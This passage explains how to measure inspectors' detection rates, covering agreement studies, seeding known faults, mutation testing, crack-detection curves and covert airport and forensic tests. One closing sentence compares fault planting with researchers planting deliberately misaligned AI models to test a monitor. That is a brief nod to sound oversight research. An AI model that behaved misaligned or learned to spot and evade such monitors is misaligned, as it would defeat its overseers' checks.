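When sensitivity halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the number of faults found drops by about 90%. Inspectors find fewer faults in the sample, so they reject fewer lots and therefore inspect far fewer items. Anyone who saw only the recorded faults and rejected lots would conclude that the supplier had improved greatly.

False alarms have the opposite effect and cause inspectors to reject good lots. If 1% of items are faulty, perfect inspectors would reject 0.4% of lots under this plan, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise that to 8%.

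Using several inspectors reduces some of these errors, but the result depends on how they combine their verdicts. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, model a fashion house where five inspectors of varying skill examine the same garments. In their middle scenario, individual inspectors miss between 5.5% and 44.5% of faulty garments and wrongly flag between 6% and 30% of sound ones. If the majority decides, the group misses 6.7% of the faulty garments and flags 4.3% of the sound ones. If all five must approve a garment, the group flags 66% of the sound ones. A company that switched from requiring all five approvals to majority voting would therefore record far fewer faults, even if its garments and inspectors stayed the same.

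These figures rest on the assumption that inspectors make mistakes independently. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that several inspectors may tend to overlook the same type of flaw. Five people all trained to ignore a certain kind of loose stitch would miss it together, so taking a vote among them would not catch it.

### Measuring the inspectors' errors

Khan and Duffuaa recommend estimating inspection errors with well-designed experiments. A common design is the agreement study, in which an expert or a more exact test first establishes which items in a set are faulty. Several inspectors then judge every item, usually two or three times each, in a different order and without seeing the earlier verdicts.

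The study shows whether each inspector is consistent, whether the inspectors agree with one another, and whether their judgments match the known status. Only the last comparison gives their sensitivity and false-alarm rate, because two inspectors who always miss the same hairline crack are still consistent and in agreement.

Agreement can also look deceptively high when faults are rare. If two inspectors each flag 20 of the same 1,000 items, but only 10 items are flagged by both, they agree on 98% of the items, mostly because both pass nearly everything. *Kappa* statistics allow for agreement by chance, but versions differ in how much they allow. Cohen's kappa, the best known, is 0.49 in this case. Gwet's version, which Maisano and colleagues mention as an indicator of agreement among inspectors, is 0.98. The choice of version can therefore greatly change how consistent the inspectors appear.

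To compare sensitivity over time, an organisation has to repeat the study with equally difficult items that the inspectors don't remember. It also needs enough faulty items. If an inspector judges 50 faulty items in each round, a fall in sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.3 is about three times the standard error of the difference, and would probably show. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 400 faulty items in each round. Having the inspector judge the same 50 items eight times would not be a substitute, because she would probably miss the same flaws again.

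Inspectors usually know they are being studied, and the test set often contains far more faults than their normal work. Both can make them perform better than usual. Because of the low-prevalence effect, an agreement study with half its items faulty could overstate everyday sensitivity, and it would not detect a decline that happens only in everyday work. Planting known faults in the normal flow of items, or re-inspecting a sample of cleared items, measures sensitivity under more realistic conditions.

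### When inspectors find nothing

Inspection can find no faults even when the fault rate is above zero. If a share *p* of items is faulty and inspection is perfect, the chance of finding no faults in *n* items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely. That value is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

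In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. It works for samples of more than about 30. If none of 1,000 patients has the complication, its rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

With imperfect inspection, the chance of finding a fault in any one item is p × Se, so the bound becomes

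upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

If an inspector finds no faults in 1,000 items and her sensitivity is 0.5, meaning she detects half the faults present, the highest fault rate consistent with her report at 95% confidence is about 0.6%. It would be 0.3% if she detected every fault. If her sensitivity drops to 0.1, the limit rises to 3%, so she could report zero faults year after year while the highest fault rate consistent with her reports rose fivefold.

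The bound also depends on how many items the inspectors check. If inspection is perfect and they find no faults in 1,000 items one year and none in 3,000 the next, the bound falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. This drop comes from the larger sample and does not show that the fault rate fell.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can mislead when analysts use them in further calculations. Suppose 20 similar factories each find no faults in 1,000 items. Applying the 0.3% upper bound to every factory would predict 60 faults in the 20,000 items. But if the factories share a fault rate, the combined result of zero in 20,000 gives a bound of 0.015%, or three faults. The paper recommends using all available information, including prior knowledge, and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

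An absence of flags can be evidence that detection has changed. An inspector with a false-alarm rate of 1% should wrongly flag about 10 of every 1,000 sound items, and the chance that she flags none of 1,000 is about one in 23,000. If her reports suddenly show no flags, even a perfect production line would not explain the change. She has probably become more reluctant to flag items or stopped looking.

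## Planting known faults to measure detection

An organisation can measure detection during ordinary work by planting known faults among the real ones and counting how many the checker finds. Some radar surveillance systems showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and to measure how well they were watching. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar test for software in the early 1970s. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, the method comes from wildlife biology. Biologists estimate the size of a population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

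In Mills's method, someone plants *S* faults, and the checker works without knowing which they are. The checker finds *s* of the planted faults and *n* real ones. The share *s*/*S* is the *planted-fault recall*. If the checker is equally likely to find a real fault and a planted one, *n* should be about the same share of the true count, so

estimated true count = n × S / s

*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) gives the example of a program with 50 planted faults. Testers find 31 of them, or 62%, along with 600 real faults. The estimated total is 600 × 50 / 31, or about 967 real faults, of which the testers have missed about 367.

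Faults planted at random across all the activity measure coverage and sensitivity together, while faults planted only in inspected items measure sensitivity alone. Correcting a detected count requires the combined figure and an *n* from which false alarms have been removed. The examples below assume full coverage and no false alarms.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose a program contains *N* real faults and *S* planted ones, and testers are equally likely to find any of them. The *n* + *s* faults they find are then like balls drawn blindly from an urn that holds *N* white balls and *S* red ones. The probability that exactly *s* of them are red is

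P(s) = C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(N + S, n + s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. To get a confidence interval, an analyst tries different values of *N* and keeps those for which the observed *s* would not be unusually high or low. With the approximation in the 1977 report, the 95% interval for McConnell's program runs from about 805 to 1,250 real faults. The testers may therefore have missed as few as 205 or as many as 650.

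The interval is much wider with fewer faults. In one of the report's examples, 25 faults are planted and the tester finds 25 in all. If four of the faults found are planted ones, the estimate is 131 real faults, with a 90% interval of 63 to 303. If seven are, the estimate drops by about half, to 64, with an interval of 37 to 123.

The simple formula also gives answers that are too high on average, because an unluckily low *s* raises the estimate by more than an equally lucky high *s* lowers it. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives a correction, which for planted faults simplifies to

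estimated true count = n × (S + 1) / (s + 1)

The correction removes nearly all the bias if the tester is almost certain to find at least one planted fault. In an example with 210 real faults and 60 planted ones, where the tester finds 60 faults in total, real and planted, the simple formula gives 224 on average and the corrected one gives 210. But the typical error is still about 60 faults, so chance affects the estimate much more than bias does. For McConnell's program, the correction only changes the estimate from 967 to 956.

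Mills also considered what to conclude when testers find every planted fault and no real ones. Suppose a program contains 19 planted faults and one real fault, all equally easy to find. The real fault is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so testers have a one in 20 chance of finding all the planted faults before it. If they find all 19 planted faults and nothing else, they can claim with 95% confidence that there are no real faults as easy to find as the planted ones. For 99% confidence, they would need 99 planted faults.

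### Testing whether faults really fell

Planted faults can also show how much of a fall in detections came from weaker detection. Suppose an organisation plants 100 faults a month and gets these results:

| | First month | Second month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults detected | 120 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Planted faults found, out of 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Estimated true count | 200 | 133 | 0.67 |

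Detections halved, but the estimated true count fell by only a third. The natural logarithm of the detected count fell by 0.69, of which 0.41 came from fewer faults and 0.29 from weaker detection (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

These estimates are subject to chance variation in both the real and the planted finds. If the real finds follow a Poisson distribution and the checker finds each planted fault independently, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

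1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + (1/s₁ − 1/S₁) + (1/s₂ − 1/S₂)

where the subscripts stand for the two months. With the numbers above, this is

1/120 + 1/60 + (1/60 − 1/100) + (1/45 − 1/100) = 0.0439

The standard error is the square root, 0.21. The logarithm of 0.67 is −0.41, and its 95% interval is −0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or −0.82 to just above zero. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.44 to 1.01.

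The raw counts alone would have given a ratio of 0.50, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.68, and anyone relying on them would have been confident that faults had fallen by at least 30%. Adjusting for planted-fault recall reduces the estimated fall from a half to a third, and the uncertainty in recall widens the interval until it just includes no change. A fall of more than half is also still possible.

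Planting more faults would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. With 200 a month and the same recall, the interval would be 0.46 to 0.96, which excludes 1, the value for no change. With an unlimited number, it would still be 0.49 to 0.91, because the counts of real faults found, 120 and 60, would still vary by chance. An organisation that wants a narrower interval than that has to compare longer periods.

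New York City has published the share of planted cases detected in a real count that it repeats each year. NYC DSS's *Homeless Outreach Population Estimate 2026 Results* (2026) describes how the city estimates the number of people sleeping in streets, parks and subways on one night each January, using the same sampling method since 2005. In the first two years, the city also placed decoys among the people being counted. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness* explains that in this type of study, trained staff dress and behave as if they were homeless and later report whether anyone counted them.

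New York City's Department of Homeless Services (NYC DHS, 2006) estimated that there were fewer homeless people in 2006 than in 2005, while the share of decoys counted rose from 70% to 85%. If the number of homeless people had stayed the same, better detection would have raised the raw count by about 21%, so weaker detection is unlikely to explain the fall.

However, the department also used the decoy results to adjust its estimate. Under Mills's formula, the same raw count in both years would have produced an estimate 18% lower in 2006. If counters had become better at finding decoys but not at finding homeless people, the correction would have created a false fall in the estimate.

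Decoys can also report why the counters missed them. According to *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method* (1997), the US Census Bureau sponsored studies in 1990 that placed observers at a sample of the street sites its staff were due to visit at night. Immediately afterwards, the observers filled in questionnaires about what had happened. A miss was a coverage problem if no counter came to the site, and a sensitivity problem if a counter came but did not count the observer.

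### How many faults to plant

Suppose an organisation wants to notice if sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A test with 80% *power* has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size if it has really happened. For a comparison of two periods at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted faults needed in each period is approximately

7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two sensitivities. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a drop from 0.8 to 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80. Smaller drops require many more:

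| Drop in sensitivity | Planted faults needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 80 |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 290 |
| 0.8 to 0.75 | 1,090 |

An organisation that can plant only 27 faults a month could still plant 80 in a quarter. About 36 are enough to detect a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6 if a long record has already established the 0.8, because chance then affects only the new period's result.

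These numbers are for detecting a change in sensitivity, not for estimating the true number of faults. For that estimate, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* recommends starting with a rough guess at the number of faults and choosing an acceptable error. If the program has about 150 faults, including the planted ones, and the acceptable standard error is 30, the report's curves give a plan of planting about 45 faults and testing until the tester has found about 45, planted or not. Planting 20 and finding 100 would be slightly more precise, but the testing would take much longer.

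Planting too many faults can change the sensitivity it is meant to measure. If 10,000 items contain 200 real faults, planting 100 more raises prevalence from 2% to 3%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, this increase may itself improve the inspectors' performance. Planting the same number of faults each month at least prevents changes in planting from affecting sensitivity.

### Charting recall month by month

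A control chart can track planted-fault recall in the same way as a detected count. If recall is usually *r* and there are *S* planted faults a month, the limits are

r ± 3 × √(r(1 − r) / S)

With 100 planted faults a month and a usual recall of 80%, the limits are 68% and 92%. If sensitivity drops to 60%, the next month's recall has about a 94% chance of falling below the lower limit. With 25 planted faults a month, the lower limit is 56% and the chance is only 27%, so the chart would take nearly four months on average to signal the drop.

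In the two-month example, if recall had usually been 60% over a long period, the limits would have been 45.3% and 74.7%. The second month's 45% would have been just below the lower limit, so a manager could have noticed that detection had weakened before treating the fall in faults as an improvement.

Recall can stay within the control limits even after detection has weakened. If sensitivity dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, a chart based on 100 planted faults a month would have only about a 29% chance of signalling the drop in any one month. To catch a gradual decline, an analyst can also compare the combined results for several months with those from an earlier period of the same length. The centre line should come from a period when someone has confirmed that detection was working well.

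The two charts are most useful side by side. If detections fall and recall stays level, the cause is more likely to be fewer faults or less activity. If both fall, the analyst needs to estimate the true counts before drawing any conclusion. If detections stay level while recall falls, the true count has probably risen, which the detections chart alone would not show.

### A protocol for planting

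The people who plant the faults should not also look for them. They need to choose the locations at random, because otherwise they may favour convenient places that inspectors also check first. McConnell recommends spreading planted faults across all of a program's functions and the full range of severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults.

Ideally, the planted faults should have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. In one of the 1977 report's examples, 60% of both the real and the planted faults are easy to find, 30% are of medium difficulty and 10% are hard. The tester finds 40% of the easy faults, about 17% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The formula still gives the right total, because the tester finds the same share of the planted faults as of the real ones. If all the planted faults had been easy, the tester would have found 40% of them instead of 29%, and the estimate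 would have been more than a quarter too low.

Organisations seldom know the true mix. They can instead calculate recall for each type and severity, but each estimate is then less precise because it uses fewer planted faults. In the example, the tester has found no hard faults, so a separate estimate for them is impossible.

A secret register should record each planted fault's location, type, severity and insertion time. The checkers should not know the locations or the number of planted faults. If they know there are exactly 20, they may relax after finding the twentieth. Managers whose bonuses depend on recall should not have access to the register either.

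When to plant faults depends on how the program is tested. McConnell advises planting them before manual testing begins if testers have no systematic way to test the same parts of the program again. With fully automated tests, programmers can plant faults at almost any time, because the tests will cover the whole program again.

An organisation should count a planted fault as found only if it reaches the records that supply the detected count. If each of three stages passes on 80% of faults, as in the earlier example of injury reports, 51% reach those records, and that is the recall to use in Mills's formula. Scoring only the first stage would give 80%. Checking the register at each stage as well would show where the other reports disappeared.

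After scoring, someone must subtract the planted faults from the detected count and remove them all, including those nobody found. McConnell warns that programmers commonly forget to remove planted faults or introduce new ones while removing them. He suggests creating each planted fault by adding only one or two lines of code, so that programmers can remove it safely by deleting those lines. He also advises removing all planted faults before final testing and release. In a factory, the register would let staff retrieve any planted faulty part that passed inspection before it reached a customer.

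### Criticisms and replies

In *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, Isoda (1995) objected that most publications on the method gave a single estimate from the simple formula and ignored its margin of error. The margin matters when a company is deciding whether to stop testing. If testers have found 95 of 100 planted faults and 190 real ones, the estimate is that 10 real faults remain, but the uncertainty in recall alone makes anything from about 3 to 24 plausible. Isoda concluded that the method requires testers to find too many faults before they can stop.

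He also argued that the method cannot work at the end of testing, because it is very difficult to plant enough faults equivalent to the real ones that remain. By then testers have removed the easier faults, and the rest may be unlike anything a programmer would think to plant.

The objection about precision matters less for judging a trend than for deciding when to stop. A manager comparing two months needs to know only whether recall has changed enough to explain the fall in detections, not whether 3 or 24 faults remain. Planting about 80 faults a month can reveal a large drop in recall. Isoda's point about equivalence still applies, especially if the real faults become subtler over time while the planted ones stay the same.

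Planting also takes effort that testers could use to find real faults. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared planting with estimating the total from how quickly new finds become rarer as testers remove faults. When testers had found only a small share of the faults, planting a few made the estimate much more precise. Once they had found about two-thirds, planting brought no net gain, because the added precision only offset the effort of finding the planted faults.

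That result assumes that finding any fault, planted or real, takes the same effort. It also has limited relevance to routine inspection. When an inspector checks each item once, her finds don't slow down as the faults run out, so her employer can't use the alternative method.

Differences between planted and real faults can cause much larger errors than the small bias in the formula. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated a program with 400 real faults and 100 planted ones. In one set of simulations, testers found real faults at half the rate of planted ones, but the analyst assumed that the rates were equal. The estimated number of real faults averaged 238 when testing stopped after half the planted faults were found, and 304 when it continued until 90% were found. When real faults were easier to find, at 1.5 times the rate of planted ones, the average estimate after finding half the planted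 faults was 525.

In these simulations, the size of this error depends on how thoroughly testers search, so it can distort a trend. A constant error would not, because if both months' estimates were 40% too low, their ratio would still be right. But suppose testers find 90% of the planted faults in one period and 50% in the next. The estimated number of real faults would fall by 22%, from 304 to 238, although there are 400 in both periods. The corrected estimate is still better than the raw count, which would fall by about 57%.

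Yip and colleagues suggest making planted faults as similar as possible to real ones, or using outside evidence to estimate how much easier one kind is to find than the other. If neither is possible, an analyst can try to estimate this difference together with the number of faults, but only after a thorough search. In simulations where the two kinds were equally easy to find and testers had found 90% of the planted faults, this method's estimates averaged 405, with a standard deviation of 37. The standard deviation was 15 when the analyst already knew that the two kinds were equally easy to find. When testers stopped after finding half the planted faults, the method produced no estimate in about 44% of the simulations.

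## When planted faults do and do not stand for real ones

The planting formula assumes that a checker is as likely to find a real fault as a planted one. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard real faults, and the checker's sensitivity is 0.9 for easy faults and 0.3 for hard ones. If all the planted faults are easy, the checker finds 90% of them, but only 120 of the 200 real faults (90 easy and 30 hard). The formula then estimates the true count as 120 / 0.9, or about 133, which is a third too low.

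On average,

estimated true count = true count × sensitivity to real faults / planted-fault recall

Here the ratio of the two sensitivities is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. A constant ratio leaves the trend intact, but a change in the ratio distorts it. The true count is 200 in every row of this table:

| What changed | Real faults (easy, hard) | Sensitivity (easy, hard) | Detected | Planted-fault recall | Estimated true count |
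|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100, 100 | 0.9, 0.3 | 120 | 0.9 | 133 |
| Both sensitivities fall by a third | 100, 100 | 0.6, 0.2 | 80 | 0.6 | 133 |
| Checker stops finding hard faults | 100, 100 | 0.9, 0 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |
| More of the faults are hard | 50, 150 | 0.9, 0.3 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the estimate falls by 25% although nothing has improved. Planted-fault recall stays at 0.9, so a manager would seem to have good evidence that detection had not weakened.

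If half the planted faults had been hard, recall in the third row would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.45, and the estimate would have stayed at 200. The fourth row is more difficult because the faults changed rather than the checker. Recall would still be 0.6, giving an estimate of 150. To get the right answer, the analyst has to sort the real faults found by difficulty and divide each group by its own recall, which gives 45 / 0.9 = 50 easy faults and 45 / 0.3 = 150 hard ones.

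### Experiments with planted software faults

Software is convenient for testing the assumption, because researchers can easily plant thousands of faults and recover old versions of a program that contain real ones. Knight and Ammann (1985) were among the first to test it, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, which appears to summarise the same work, describes 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed.

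Some planted errors caused failures quickly and others very slowly, and the same was true of the programmers' own errors. The experimenters concluded that planted and real errors were about equally hard to find. But errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, so planting the same types of errors as the real ones doesn't ensure that they are equally hard to find. Planted errors also occasionally corrected real ones, so planting can change the number of real errors.

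*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared detection rates for real faults and *mutants*. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus. The main test program was Space, about 5,900 lines of code from the European Space Agency with 38 known real faults. The researchers ran 5,000 random sets of 100 tests each on the real faults and on a sample of the mutants. The average set detected 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants.

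They also studied seven smaller programs in which experienced engineers had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The tests detected a share of these faults that was 6 to 34 percentage points lower than the share of mutants they detected. Andrews and colleagues think the hand-planted faults were harder to find than real ones, partly because the engineers had discarded about 38% of the original faults as too easy and 18% as too hard. A company that used such faults to correct its count of detected faults would overestimate the number of real ones. However, the comparison is indirect because only Space had real faults, and it was much larger than the other programs.

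Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more real faults (357, from five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code in total), along with 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. They called the fault *coupled* to mutants if the added test also caught at least one mutant that the other tests had missed.

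By this definition, 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants. Better or additional kinds of automatic change could have covered 32 of the other 95. The researchers found no obvious change that would produce a matching mutant for the remaining 63, which were more than a sixth of all the real faults.

Some of the coupling arose because the added test ran more of the program. It caught further mutants in 94% of cases when it reached code that the other tests had not, compared with 59% when it reached no new code.

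The 73% is more useful as evidence about trends than as a measure of detection. It is not a detection rate, and it doesn't show that tests find mutants and real faults equally often. If tests can no longer find a coupled fault, they will probably miss some mutants too, which may lower planted-fault recall. But they could start missing all 63 faults without any change in the number of mutants they catch, as in the third row of the table.

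The result also depends on how strictly researchers define coupling. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured coupling between 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults on a graded scale. Only 51% of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Most planted faults of this kind may therefore add little information about real faults.

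All these studies are also limited to "real" faults that somebody eventually found. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with an existing test and isolate from other changes. The sample therefore leaves out faults that nobody has noticed or can write a test for, which are the ones an estimate of missed faults most needs to include.

### Making planted bugs more realistic

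Later researchers tried to make planted faults more like real ones. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that reads users' bug reports to decide where to plant a fault, then applies patterns taken from past faults. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compared this tool with three others by checking how many real faults had a planted counterpart that behaved similarly. The share was 76% for IBIR and 65% for PiTest, a conventional mutation tool. For the two tools that use machine learning, it was 61% (µBERT) and 10% (DeepMutation). The study also found that planted faults whose code resembles a real fault do not necessarily behave like one.

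That finding weakens a common argument that planted faults are realistic. *DebugBench* (2024) used language models to plant bugs in code from programming forums and argued that the bugs did not differ significantly from real ones. It reported that the planted bugs covered most of the bug types in an older collection, and it had two AI models judge how likely such bugs were to occur in practice. Neither test shows whether a checker would find the planted bugs as often as real ones.

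*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models on reviewing hardware designs that contained either real bugs, which language models had introduced while writing the designs, or mutants planted in correct versions of the same designs. In 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 mutants (1.8%). One possible reason is that a mutant changes a single visible symbol, while a real bug is in code that a language model generated to look right.

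A difference of this size hardly affects an estimate of the total number of faults, but it greatly affects an estimate of how many were missed. The reviewers found 476 of the real bugs and 98.2% of the mutants, so Mills's formula would give 476 / 0.982, or about 485 real bugs, which is only 4% too low. But this implies that the reviewers missed 9 bugs, when they missed 28. An organisation that wants to know how many faults get past a good checker therefore needs planted faults that closely match the real ones.

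The method of planting faults can also favour particular checkers. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) points out that EvilCoder, a tool for planting security bugs, relies on programs that analyse code without running it. Its bugs share the limits of those programs, so they may give misleading results when used to test similar analysis tools. Likewise, an inspector who plants the faults she knows how to look for will overestimate her own sensitivity.

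*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) raises a related worry about fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of unusual inputs to software to make it fail. Planted bugs often come in only a few types and may not fit the logic of the surrounding code. If developers tune a fuzzer to find them, its score can rise even though it gets no better at finding bugs that programmers make. The correction would then show a fall in real bugs that had not happened, as with New York's decoys.

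### Detection as a function of flaw size

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks don't have to divide flaws into easy and hard ones, because they can measure a crack's length. A *probability-of-detection curve* gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. To draw one, engineers prepare specimens with cracks of known size and have inspectors examine them, along with some sound specimens, using the normal equipment and procedure. They then fit a curve to the hits and misses. A common form is

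POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀ / a)ᵏ)

where *a* is the size of the flaw, a₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and *k* determines how steeply detection improves with size. If a₅₀ is 1 mm and *k* is 4, inspectors find 19% of cracks 0.7 mm long, 50% of those 1 mm long and 94% of those 2 mm long.

Engineers usually summarize the curve with a₉₀/₉₅, the flaw size that inspectors find 90% of the time with 95% confidence. On the fitted curve above, detection reaches 90% at 1.73 mm. But another set of specimens would give a slightly different curve, so engineers calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the curve and use the size at which that limit reaches 90%. This size is always larger than the one from the fitted curve, but the difference shrinks as the number of specimens grows. The US Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A recommends at least 60 flaws for tests that record only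 hits and misses.

A simpler method uses flaws of a single size. If inspectors find 29 out of 29, their detection rate for that size is at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If they miss one, they need to find 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

The curve shows how a count can fall even if inspectors detect cracks of each size as well as before. Suppose 100 parts have 2 mm cracks, and a change in production shortens the cracks to 1 mm. Detections fall from 94 to 50. The shorter cracks may be safer, but 100 parts are still cracked. If every test specimen has a 2 mm crack, planted-fault recall will stay at 94% and the estimated number of cracked parts will fall by almost half.

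With a full curve, an analyst can estimate how many cracks of each size exist by dividing the number found by the chance of detecting a crack of that size. Forty-seven finds at 2 mm represent about 50 cracks, and 25 finds at 1 mm represent another 50. The method is unreliable for very small cracks. If inspectors find only 1% of them, a single find adds 100 to the estimate, and if they find none the estimate is zero.

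Detection can also weaken without much change in a single summary figure. If worn equipment makes inspectors worse at finding cracks under 1 mm but has no effect on longer ones, the count of small cracks falls, but a₉₀/₉₅ may hardly change. Engineers who use the curve to follow a trend therefore need to repeat the tests across the whole range of crack sizes, with the people and equipment used in everyday inspections.

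### Projected images and covert tests at airports

Airport security agencies plant faults in two ways that test different things. One of them, *threat image projection*, inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial if she flagged the bag, or that she missed one if she cleared it. This gives agencies a steady supply of results from ordinary shifts and gives screeners feedback. It also makes threats less rare, which may counteract the low-prevalence effect.

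However, the method tests only whether a screener recognises a threat in an image. It doesn't test whether the machine would have shown a real bomb clearly, whether a colleague would have found it when searching the bag, or whether anyone would have noticed it under a passenger's coat. Screeners may also come to recognise pictures that appear repeatedly.

Covert testers try to carry real or imitation weapons through the whole checkpoint. In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Projected images don't test pat-downs, so a high score on them would not have ruled out that failure.

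Three detections in 70 attempts is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%, so the sample was large enough to show that detection was poor in these tests. Screeners may miss less than 96% of the weapons that passengers carry, because many passengers have forgotten about a pocket knife or gun and made no attempt to hide it. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his testers were auditors with no special training, so the failures did not depend on unusual skill at concealment.

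The department replaced the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new procedures, retraining for officers and further tests of the equipment. The TSA also stopped sending some unvetted passengers through its faster lanes. In 2017 ABC News reported that testers were still getting items through about 80% of the time, according to a source who had seen the results. If both figures are right, detection had risen from about 4% to 20%. But the government did not publish how many later tests there were or how testers hid the items, so chance or easier tests could explain part of the difference.

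### When the checker knows about the test

Covert tests measure everyday work only if they stay secret. In 2006 the inspector general's office reported that security staff at San Francisco airport had tracked covert testers on foot and on surveillance cameras in 2003 and 2004, and warned screeners that the testers were coming. The results therefore showed how well screeners performed when they expected a test.

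Proficiency tests in forensic laboratories are either *declared*, meaning analysts know they are being tested, or *blind*, meaning the tests are disguised as ordinary cases. In a 2014 census by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 95% of publicly funded crime laboratories used declared tests and 10% used blind ones.

In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported on 13 laboratories that were sent urine samples prepared by the CDC as if they came from patients at drug-treatment clinics. Individual laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones.

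Declared tests may also be easier than casework. The president of Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells such tests, told a US national commission in 2015 that forensic laboratories favour easy ones. A gap between declared and blind results can therefore reflect both extra care and easier samples. A laboratory could separate the two only by using equally difficult samples in declared and blind tests.

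Blind testing can be done on a large scale, although it takes work to make a sample's packaging, paperwork and origin convincing. A programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 (Hundl et al., 2020). Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 of those as tests, about 6%.

A change in the share of tests that checkers recognise can create a false trend. Suppose a checker finds 95% of faults when she recognises a test and 60% otherwise. If she recognises 6% of the tests, planted-fault recall is 62%. If she later learns to recognise half of them, recall rises to 78%. If her everyday work stays the same and she finds 120 of 200 real faults in both periods, the estimated true count still falls from 193 to 155, a false improvement of 20%.

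The organisation can find out whether checkers recognise planted items by asking them to report any item they suspect is a test, as well as any faults they find. Some of their suspicions will be right by chance, so the organisation should also count how often they mistake ordinary items for tests. If they suspect 6% of the planted items and 6% of the ordinary ones, they can't tell the two kinds apart.

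### Choosing and refreshing planted faults

An organisation should plant faults across the whole range of difficulty and report recall for each level. It should measure difficulty by how often checkers find a fault, not by how realistic the fault looks. One way is to show new planted faults and past real ones to checkers who have seen neither. A few hard faults can be enough to reveal a collapse in detection. A checker who usually finds 30% of hard faults has about a 3% chance of missing all ten in a set of ten.

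Escapes, the faults found only after passing inspection, are a good source of hard cases. They should not make up the whole set, because they are a sample of what the checker misses. In the opening example, the checker misses 10 easy faults and 70 hard ones. If the planted faults had the same mix, measured recall would be 37.5%, and the estimated true count would be 320 instead of 200. Past escapes also leave out any kind of fault that no one has found yet.

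Someone also needs to confirm that each planted fault really is a fault. In *RTLReviewBench*, most AI reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations used to decide which designs were faulty. Mutation testers have a similar problem with changes that do not affect how a program behaves. If 10 of 100 planted faults are harmless, even a perfect checker may find only 90.

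Planted faults need regular replacement, because checkers learn to recognise old ones and production changes the kinds of fault that occur. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, which would look like a change in sensitivity. To avoid this, the organisation can use both sets for a month. If checkers find 80% of the old set and 65% of the new one, 65% becomes the baseline for the new set. The organisation can also keep a few old faults in use. If checkers get better at finding those but not new faults of similar difficulty, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones.

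Researchers who plant deliberately misaligned AI models to test a monitor face the same choices about difficulty and secrecy.

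## Looking again at what was cleared

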